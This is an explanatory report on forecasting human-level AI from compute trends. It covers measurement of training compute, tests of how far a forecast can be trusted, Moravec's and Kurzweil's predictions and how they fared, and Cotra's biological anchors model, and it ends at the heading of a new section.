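# Forecasting human-level AI from compute trends: science or speculation?

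## What a compute-based forecast is and how its credibility can be tested

A compute-based forecast of human-level AI is a date, or a spread of probabilities over dates, that a forecaster works out from the growth of computing power. Researchers have published such forecasts since the 1980s. The reasoning is simple in outline. Training an AI system takes a certain amount of computation, the amount that developers can afford rises every year, and so at some point it should pass whatever a human-level system needs. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, found that the central estimates of such models now fall in the 2030s. (Language models drafted most of that review; RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

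In this report, human-level AI means an AI system that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Forecasters define it differently, and stricter definitions give later dates. Some forecast transformative AI instead, which is AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

### Three quantities and a formula

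Compute is computing work, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Researchers measure the total compute used in a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

A forecaster needs to know how much compute the largest training runs use today and by what factor that amount grows each year. The forecaster must also estimate the training requirement, which is the amount of compute that would be enough to train the target system.

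Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, as programmers keep finding more efficient methods. To account for it, forecasters use effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. For example, if physical compute grows fivefold a year and better methods halve the compute needed each year (a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic simple), effective compute grows tenfold a year. Forecasters have to state the training requirement in terms of the same base year's methods for the comparison to be meaningful.

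If effective compute stands at E today and grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it stands at E × gᵗ. Setting that equal to the requirement and taking logarithms gives the time to arrival:

years to arrival = log(training requirement ÷ present effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If a forecast puts the compute gap at a factor of a million, or six orders of magnitude (factors of ten), the gap closes in 6 years at tenfold annual growth and in 12.6 years at threefold. The table gives some rates in between, along with the delay if the true requirement is ten times larger than the forecaster thought.

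| Yearly growth factor | Years to close a gap of a million | Extra years if the requirement is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

Because of the logarithm, a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the forecast by only a year or two when growth is fast. The method is therefore less sensitive to errors than it looks, though only if they are modest. The formula also holds g constant. A forecaster who expects growth to slow has to calculate it year by year, but the logic is the same.

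### What is measured and what is inferred

Developers sometimes publish how much compute they used to train a model, and when they don't, researchers estimate it from indirect evidence. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI, lists Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a forecaster started from that figure and estimated that human-level AI requires 5 × 10³² FLOP, the gap would be a factor of a million, as in the example above.

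Developers often don't publish such totals. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, describes two main ways to estimate them. Where the model's design and the amount of training data are public, researchers can count the operations directly. Otherwise, they multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed, and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. For ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020, the developers reported roughly 2,500 days of work on a chip called the V100, which can do 125 trillion FLOP/s. If the chips ran at 30% of that speed, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

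The database also gives error bands. At 90% confidence, an estimate marked "Confident" should lie within a factor of 3 of the truth, one marked "Likely" within a factor of 10, and one marked "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is marked "Speculative" because it depends on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. Under the formula, however, a 31-fold error in present compute moves the arrival date by only about two years if compute grows fivefold a year.

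The growth rate comes from fitting a trend line to many such estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Training compute for AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI.

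Even a measured trend depends on which models are counted. When Epoch AI analysed data up to May 2024, it found that training compute for the ten largest models of their time had grown 4.2-fold a year after 2018 if it excluded two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and 3.3-fold if it included them. Compute for language models as a group had grown 9.5-fold a year since 2017, which its researchers attributed to a small field catching up with the rest of AI. New models also do not always use more compute than earlier ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

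A forecaster has to decide how far to extend a past trend. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Forecasting* treats compute trends as a good basis for prediction but points out that physical and economic limits must eventually end them. Some of those limits may be close. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 (on a logarithmic scale), and Epoch AI calculates that by around 2027 runs will reach about nine months, beyond which lengthening them makes little economic sense. If nothing replaced that third, growth would drop from fivefold to roughly threefold a year. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, based on figures in Epoch AI's dashboard, so the largest training runs can't outpace supply indefinitely.

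Forecasters have to infer the training requirement, because nobody has trained a system that observers agree is human-level across cognitive work. Some start from a biological anchor, a quantity taken from biology such as the brain's computing rate. Others use a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute. A more recent approach tracks the time horizon instead of estimating a requirement in FLOP. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Forecasters still have to infer which horizon counts as human-level.

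Epoch AI drew the same distinction in a 2022 guide to the best-known forecast of this type, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020. Epoch AI considered it fairly straightforward to estimate whether developers can afford a given amount of compute in a given year, since there are trends to extend, but wrote that asking how much they need "opens a big can of worms". Cotra's own candidates for the requirement range from about 10²⁸ to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. If compute grows fivefold a year, that range represents nearly 19 years of growth, compared with two years for the worst class of error in measuring present compute. Better record-keeping would reduce the measurement error but not the uncertainty about the requirement.

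### Forecasts, projections, backtests and calibration

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as that it will rain in Leeds tomorrow. A conditional projection is a claim about what would happen if stated assumptions held. One example is the arrival time on a car's navigation screen, which holds if traffic stays as it is and the driver doesn't stop. If the driver stops and arrives late, that doesn't show the projection was wrong, because one of its assumptions didn't hold.

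The arrival formula by itself yields only conditional projections. For example, if the gap is a factor of a million and growth stays at fivefold a year, it follows arithmetically that the gap will close in 8.6 years. The projection becomes a forecast when somebody asserts that both conditions hold, or assigns probabilities to them. Much of the argument about compute-based dates is about those assertions and probabilities.

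Backtesting a method means running it on past data only and comparing its output with what happened next. For example, a shopkeeper who orders stock by adding 5% to last year's sales can apply the rule to sales from 2015 to 2020 and see how well it would have done in 2021. The rule must not be based on anything from 2021.

A backtest can easily go wrong by including the outcome in the data used to predict it, as an example from Epoch AI shows. Its researchers started from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP and released in May 2020, and projected training compute forward at fourfold to fivefold growth a year. For March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, this gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to their estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. But they had fitted the growth rate to data that ran to 2024 and so included GPT-4. They then repeated the exercise using only models from before GPT-3. Growth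 in that sample ranged from threefold to sevenfold a year, depending on which models they counted, which gives roughly 7 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4 still falls inside this range. Only the second exercise is a true backtest, and it is less impressive because the top of its range is ten times the bottom. The figure for GPT-4 is also speculative, so the outcome is less certain than the prediction. And the exercise tests only how fast compute grows, not what AI systems can do with more of it.

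Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. A single day's weather can't show whether a 70% forecast was right or wrong.

### Six tests

The six tests below assess how far a compute-based date can be trusted. Each covers something that can go wrong in getting from the data to the date. The tests are motivated largely by the weaknesses that Sarma and colleagues identify in AI forecasting.

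1. The forecaster names a target that other people can score. An outsider should be able to tell, on any given day, whether the event has happened. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher means the first capable system in a laboratory and the economist means a changed labour market.

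2. The forecaster states the conditions. Suppose investment collapses, or a war cuts off the supply of chips. Readers then need to know whether the forecast has failed or has merely stopped applying. There is a practical reason too, which Sarma and colleagues stress: a bare probability is of little use to a government that wants to know what its own decisions would change. Forecasts can also alter their own conditions, since an optimistic one draws in money and talent.

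3. Somebody has checked the link between the measured quantity and the predicted quantity on new data. Here the measured quantity is usually compute, while the prediction concerns what AI systems can do. A formula with enough adjustable parts will fit the data from which its makers built it, so only data that they had not seen can show whether it holds more widely. Circularity is a real danger. Where developers disclose very little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and it warns researchers to leave those estimates out of any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute.

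4. The forecaster carries the uncertainty through the calculation. If the gap of a million could be a thousand times smaller or larger, then at fivefold growth the answer is anything from 4.3 to 12.9 years, and "8.6 years" on its own misleads. The point has force because some inputs, such as estimates of the brain's computing capacity, span orders of magnitude, as Sarma and colleagues note.

5. There are repeated outcomes to score. Nobody can judge calibration from one event, and the first human-level system will arrive at most once. As of early 2026, Sarma and colleagues counted no resolved forecast of AGI. They also doubt that a good record on short, well-specified questions carries over to long and vague ones. A forecaster can still make the method produce smaller predictions along the way, such as the size of the largest training run each year, and let others keep score.

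6. Independent researchers have replicated the result. People with no stake in the model rebuild it, look for coding errors and try other assumptions, which Sarma and colleagues describe as standard practice in other sciences where a great deal depends on the predictions. A date that only its author can reproduce may come from a slip in a spreadsheet, or from a choice that the author never noticed making.

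## Moravec and Kurzweil: when computers would match the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made one of the earliest compute-based forecasts, basing his estimate of the computing power required on the human eye. He published the argument in the book *Mind Children* (1988) and revised it in the article *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The inventor Ray Kurzweil took up the idea in two popular books and added the dates 2029 and 2045. Both men forecast when hardware would match the brain and, separately, when machines would match people, but readers have often confused the two forecasts.

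### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec needed a piece of nervous tissue whose work a computer could also do. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it fairly well and because he had spent years writing programs that let robots see.

The 1998 version of the calculation starts from the roughly one million nerve fibres that leave the retina. Each fibre carries signals about edges and movement in a small patch of the image about ten times a second, so the retina makes ten million detections a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations a second.

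In 1988 Moravec had estimated that matching the brain would take 10 teraops. He used the same figure for the retina but scaled it up by the number of neurons. He later scaled by volume instead, which raised the requirement tenfold. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), a short history of his own forecasts, he explained that he switched because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

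Other estimates differed. Ralph Merkle's *Brain limits* uses a similar argument to get a range of 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is wide largely because estimates of the number of nerve cells in the brain ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹². Anders Sandberg, one of the respondents in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), doubted that the retina is typical, because it is flat and highly optimised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Sandberg instead counted signals between columns of cortical cells and got 10¹⁶. Moravec replied that the result of a computation matters, not the number of switching events behind it, and that relying on the retina might make the estimate too high or too low.

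These estimates span four orders of magnitude. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that is a difference of 20 years in the date.

Moravec had one outside check on his estimate for the brain, but it was weak. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, its chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he took the close match as support. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, and if Moravec's estimate had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

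### The price of computing

For the other half of the forecast, Moravec plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought since 1900, using data on 150 machines. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s.

Apple's iBook laptop of 1999 cost $1,600 and ran at a little over 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS takes a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. That would happen in 2017 if speed doubled every year, in 2025 if it doubled every 18 months, and in 2034 if it doubled every two years. Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. He knew engineers were warning that chips could not shrink much further, but pointed out that engineers had published similar warnings in the mid-1970s, after which progress sped up.

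In 1988, Moravec projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 teraops before 2010 and that a $1,000 personal computer would do the same by 2030. For the price to fall ten-thousandfold in 20 years, it must halve every 18 months.

### What Moravec predicted for human-level machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue attacking the use of biology to predict when AI will arrive, opens with an imaginary Moravec who projects strong AI for about 2010. In the comments, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called this uncharitable and probably a misreading. He traced it to the sentence about the $10 million supercomputer, which gives a date for hardware, assuming the rate of improvement continues. Carl Shulman and the essayist Gwern Branwen also objected. Gwern read the 1998 article as saying that the research can only really start once researchers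 have cheap hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec may have updated his argument between 1988 and 1998. That is a fair point, so the later article can't settle what Moravec meant in the earlier book.

Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) has a section headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books also understood him to mean forty years. In the book's opening sentence, quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1988), Moravec expects robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, so by 2038.

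Moravec also recalled that by the mid-1980s, even a supercomputer for AI had seemed unlikely to him. In 1998 he gave an economic reason: nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. He thought humanlike machines would make sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. So the supercomputer date was never his date for strong AI, and Yudkowsky's reading is wrong.

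But Moravec had once made a forecast much like the one Yudkowsky attributes to him. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he compared the standard laboratory computer, the PDP-10, with human vision. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to a million-pixel picture. By his estimate, the visual system does 10,000 of those operations a second, so the computer was 1.6 million times too slow. He concluded that engineers could close a millionfold gap in ten years and that human equivalence might come "by the next decade". That did not happen, partly because he had been imagining a project on the scale of the Apollo programme and nobody funded one.

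After *Mind Children*, Moravec separated his forecasts for hardware more explicitly from his forecasts for intelligent machines. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he set out a timetable in which robots first follow fixed programs, then learn, then simulate their surroundings, and by 2030–2040 also reason. In *Robot* (1998), he predicted that machines would reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050.

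| Moravec writing in | Computing needed for a brain | When the hardware arrives | When machines reach human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | up to a million PDP-10s | within ten years | perhaps the 1980s |
| 1988 | 10 teraops | before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 | 2028, and common by 2038 |
| 1991 | 10 teraops | in less than fifty years | 2030–2040 for most human abilities |
| 1998–1999 | 100 teraops | before 2030 in home computers | 2040 |

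Between 1988 and 1999, Moravec pushed back his forecast for human-level machines by twelve years but kept his date for cheap hardware at about 2030. The delay presumably reflects his judgement about software and robotics, because it doesn't follow from the hardware calculation.

### Does ability follow hardware?

In *Power and Presence*, a chapter of *Robot*, Moravec (1998) wrote that growth in computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. As evidence, he wrote that computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful from 1960 to 1990, but AI laboratories, short of money, bought ever cheaper machines, stayed at about 1 MIPS and made poor progress. After 1990 the power available to an AI program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

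The economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer mattered. If it was the typical researcher's, he argued, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. He also pointed out that Moravec's success stories came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because they thought those fields needed so much computing. These researchers worked instead on problems they believed were limited by a lack of knowledge, where faster machines might not help.

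Moravec answered with a toy model. He supposed that 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation costing $100,000 a year, and that the price of computing halves every year. In this model, full AI arrives in year 20, when the workstations reach 100 million MIPS. If funders instead spend everything on ten researchers with supercomputers, the hardware is ready in year 14, but he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that the model still needed a function relating the number of successful trials to researchers and machines. This seems right, and the gap is serious, because the model needs that function to turn a date for hardware into a date for AI.

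To his credit, Moravec said what would count against his assumption. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for *Scientific American*, he wrote that if it was wrong, people would eventually find skills that robots lacked even with enough computing power to match a whole brain. As an earlier milestone, he predicted that by 2010 robots with the mind of a lizard, running at 5,000 MIPS, would be able to do almost any simple chore, such as dusting or taking out the garbage.

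Desktop processors passed 5,000 MIPS well before 2010, but the household robots on sale that year vacuumed floors and did little else. Moravec had foreseen the robot vacuum cleaner, but the ability in his larger milestone came later than he forecast, even though the hardware came early. This does not meet his condition for refutation, which requires a machine with the power of a whole brain, but it suggests that skill can lag hardware by several years.

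### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil (1999) estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would match that by about 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he reviewed several estimates between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, including Moravec's, and adopted 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He kept the date of about 2020.

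Kurzweil went beyond a price trend to make a bolder claim about growth, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argued that people use each generation of technology to build the next, so progress is exponential and the rate of growth itself rises over time. As evidence, he plotted the price of computing across five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Each time one technology approached its limits, engineers had moved to another, and he expected them to do so again when chips stopped shrinking.

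Kurzweil forecasts human-level AI by 2029. He defines it as a machine that passes the Turing test, meaning that judges who hold typed conversations with the machine and a person cannot tell which is which. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a $20,000 bet on the forecast, with written rules that let outsiders judge whether it comes true. Kurzweil expected the hardware by about 2020 and allowed most of another decade for the software, which he thought would come from scanning and modelling regions of the brain.

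Kurzweil based his 2045 date for what he calls the singularity on another hardware calculation. He projected that $1,000 would by then buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add capacity for 10³⁵ calculations per second each year. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each come to 10²⁶, so the machines built in that one year would have a billion times the capacity of all humanity. The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation equates capacity with intelligence and doesn't account for the software the machines would run.

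### How his dated predictions have fared

The 1999 book makes many predictions for 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil graded the 2009 predictions himself in 2010 and counted 86% of 147 as correct or essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 separate statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A little over 40% of the ratings were true or weakly true. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Only about a quarter were true or weakly true, and more than half were outright false.

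Forty per cent is a respectable score for specific claims made ten years ahead. The drop at twenty years matters more here, because a forecast made in 1999 of human-level AI in 2029 is thirty years ahead. The scoring is limited because the volunteers were not a random sample, many of the statements are not independent, and a prediction that came true two years late counts as a miss. But the gap between 86% and 40% is a good reason not to let forecasters score their own predictions.

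### Allen's objection and Kurzweil's reply

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticised the forecast. They argued that accelerating returns describes the past and could stop holding at any time. They also argued that faster hardware was not enough, because they thought writing the software required a detailed scientific understanding of how the brain produces thought. They expected progress towards that understanding to slow because of a "complexity brake", in which the more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and elaborate theory they need for the next step. They expected people still to be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

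Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that software improves exponentially too. He cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold gain, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. On complexity, he argued that the genome, which holds the design of the brain, compresses to about 50 million bytes. He concluded that the brain must contain a lot of repetition, so researchers don't have to understand every connection separately.

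The planning problem is a single example from a field where the goal is exact and programmers can measure every improvement. It shows that software can improve quickly, but not how far away human-level software was in 2011. Kurzweil's genome argument is better, though short genetic instructions can still be very hard to work out from the brain they produce.

Developers built today's language models by training large networks on text, without the detailed theory of the brain that both sides had assumed would come first. So the complexity brake, even if it is real in neuroscience, did not hold AI back as Allen and Greaves expected. Kurzweil's main route to the software was not the one that worked either.

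### The hardware forecasts against actual prices

Moravec's supercomputer forecast came true early and at a lower price than he predicted. He noted that by 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured them at over 10 trillion operations a second.

The personal computer also met Moravec's original target, for which he had allowed $1,000 and until 2030. Microsoft's Xbox Series X, a games console that went on sale in November 2020 for $499, has a top speed of 12 trillion FLOP/s. His revised target of 100 teraops is close to being met as well. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, launched in January 2025 at $1,999, has a top speed of about 105 trillion FLOP/s. That price is roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, although the buyer still needs a computer to put the card in. The comparison is rough, since Moravec's MIPS reflect typical programs and graphics chips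 approach their top speed only on work that splits into many parallel parts.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast failed by his own measure. At the Xbox's price, $1,000 bought about 2.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2020, roughly a four-hundredth of the 10¹⁶ he had projected. At the RTX 5090's price, it bought about a two-hundredth of that projection in 2025, and only about a sixth even counting the card's very coarse 4-bit operations, which many AI programs can use. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grows by about 30% a year, doubling every 2.6 years. Kurzweil's theory of accelerating returns predicted that growth would speed up, but this is much slower than the yearly doubling of the late 1990s.

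Moravec's success confirms that the price of computing fell about as fast as his forecast required. It does not confirm his estimate of the brain's computing power, because the Xbox's speed of 12 trillion FLOP/s in 2020 does not depend on whether a brain needs 10¹² or 10¹⁶ operations a second. It also does not confirm that human-level software soon follows the hardware. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, already treated hardware speed and ways of creating the software as separate questions.

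Moravec's 100 teraops is the computing power needed to run a finished program, not to train it. For training, he suggested that factories might use supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, which for a human-level robot means 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that speed, training Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take about 160 years.

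## Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated the compute needed to train a human-level machine, which is far larger than the compute needed to run one, the quantity Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated. (TAI stands for transformative AI.) Ajeya Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and for several years her forecast was the one that others in the field argued with. Her median date of about 2050 now looks late to most forecasters, so the report is of interest mainly as history and as a detailed example of the method.

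Cotra's target was a "transformative model", a single trained model that would amount to transformative AI if people ran many copies of it. By "transformative" she meant raising economic growth tenfold, from about 3% a year to about 30%. She thought a model would have to automate a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of scientific research to cause that increase.

Cotra then asked in which year some AI project could afford to train such a model. To answer this, she had to estimate how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods and project how much developers would be able to pay for. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, her post releasing the files, she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to pass single charts around.

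### The brain's computing rate

Cotra started from the work of Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, who published *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* in 2020. Carlsmith used several methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software.

The most direct estimate of the brain's computation counts signals. A human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes a signal to the next, and a signal crosses each one between once every ten seconds and twice a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one crossing, multiplying these figures gives a range from 10¹³ to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Biologists can estimate the number of synapses and the rate of signals from measurements, but nobody can measure the FLOP per crossing, because that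 depends on how much of a cell's chemistry contributes to its computing.

Carlsmith also scaled up from tissue that biologists understand well, as Moravec had done with the retina, and looked to physics for an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain running on about 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. His central estimate is ten times Moravec's revised one, but the gap of six orders of magnitude between 10¹⁵ and 10²¹ better shows how little anyone knows. He also pointed out that having a fast enough computer doesn't mean knowing how to build or train the software.

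Cotra used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as her central estimate for the brain and multiplied it by ten, assuming that human designs would be somewhat less efficient than nature's. She cited a brief investigation by Paul Christiano, who found that human technologies typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts. Her transformative model therefore performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much material as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words.

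### From running a model to training it

During training, a neural network adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. A network with more parameters needs more data. Cotra wrote the training requirement as a product:

training compute = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the compute per subjective second and P is the number of parameters. K × Pᵅ is the number of data points needed to train the model. Cotra estimated K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8 from learning theory and earlier training runs. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that make up one data point.

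Cotra estimated P, the number of parameters, from existing networks, which perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. A model working at human speed would process perhaps 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, because people speak two or three words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. She chose about 30 FLOP per parameter per second from the range these figures imply, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

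With those values the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points. If each takes one subjective year, or 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, the training requirement is 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. If each takes one second, the requirement is about 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The choice of H alone changes the requirement by more than seven orders of magnitude.

The effective horizon length is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made a model better or worse. One word is enough for a model that predicts the next word of a text, but a model that runs a company might need years. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible.

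Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts with how slowly machines learn. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 3,000 years' worth of human reading, and DeepMind trained AlphaStar on 400,000 years of the video game StarCraft, whereas professional players need a few years. A transformative model would have to pick up new skills as fast as people do. Cotra doubted that researchers could write a training method that efficient by hand, so they would have to train models to be good at learning. Natural selection similarly made animals better at learning, with feedback about once a generation. This comparison suggests a horizon of months or years.

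Cotra also gave reasons why the horizon might be much shorter. People can judge a model's individual steps instead of waiting for the final outcome, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. Developers can break a long problem into short steps of reasoning and train the model on those. Some skills learned over short horizons may also carry over to longer tasks. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system learned to win with a horizon of about two minutes because its fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

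It is very hard to say how these considerations balance out. In one toy version, Cotra supposed that a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. Forecasters in 2020 could not determine this share by experiment. An 80% share gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes, while a 20% share gives a horizon of 4.4 years and a training requirement about 150,000 times larger.

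In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of the report for general readers, Holden Karnofsky wrote that technical reviewers found Cotra's choice of horizons its most contentious part. Some thought the horizons were too long. Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, agreed that she had erred on the side of caution.

### The six anchors and their weights

Cotra set up six hypotheses about the training requirement, covering several horizons and comparisons with biology. She gave each hypothesis its own probability distribution and a weight. The table uses the numbers from her report because those in other people's summaries sometimes differ slightly.

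| Anchor | What it counts | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32, with an upward adjustment | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computing rate, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
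| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any anchor suggests | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP in total. DeepMind had already used about a tenth of that on AlphaStar, for roughly $1 million. Because machines need much more experience than people, Cotra raised the estimate by three orders of magnitude, an adjustment she described as somewhat arbitrary.

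She then adjusted all six distributions to make low compute requirements less likely. If 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP were enough, she argued, some rich company would already have trained a transformative model. She set the probability of any requirement below 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, with smaller reductions for larger requirements. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and barely changed the other four. The lifetime median rose from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

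For the genome anchor, Cotra noted that natural selection searched through genomes rather than all possible brains, and that the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes. If researchers could find a design that compact, they would need far fewer data points, though each would still take years of experience. Cotra was sceptical and proposed a check. A mouse genome is about as long as a human one, so by the same logic a mouse-sized model that learns new video games as quickly as a person should have cost only two or three million dollars to train. Researchers had tried and failed to build such models. Training an ordinary neural network to do this would have cost about $200 million, which better explains the failure.

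The evolution anchor is the most speculative. The first neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, or about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor performed about 10,000 FLOP/s, roughly as much as a nematode, a tiny worm with a few thousand synapses, and that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period. Cotra took the population figure from a blog post estimating the number of wild animals, and wrote that she had not investigated these inputs thoroughly.

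Cotra set the weights by working down from the hypothesis that required the most compute. She thought it about 90% likely that the evolution anchor or one requiring less compute would be enough, and about 80% likely that the long-horizon network or one requiring less would be. She gave a combined 35% to the three anchors requiring the least compute, and the remaining weights follow by subtraction. She presented these figures as her own opinions and wrote that 75% instead of 90%, or a third instead of 80%, would also be defensible.

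The combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Its midpoint is near the median of the medium-horizon anchor, around 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, because the three anchors with lower compute estimates have 35% of the weight, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's weight brings the total to 50%.

### When somebody could afford it

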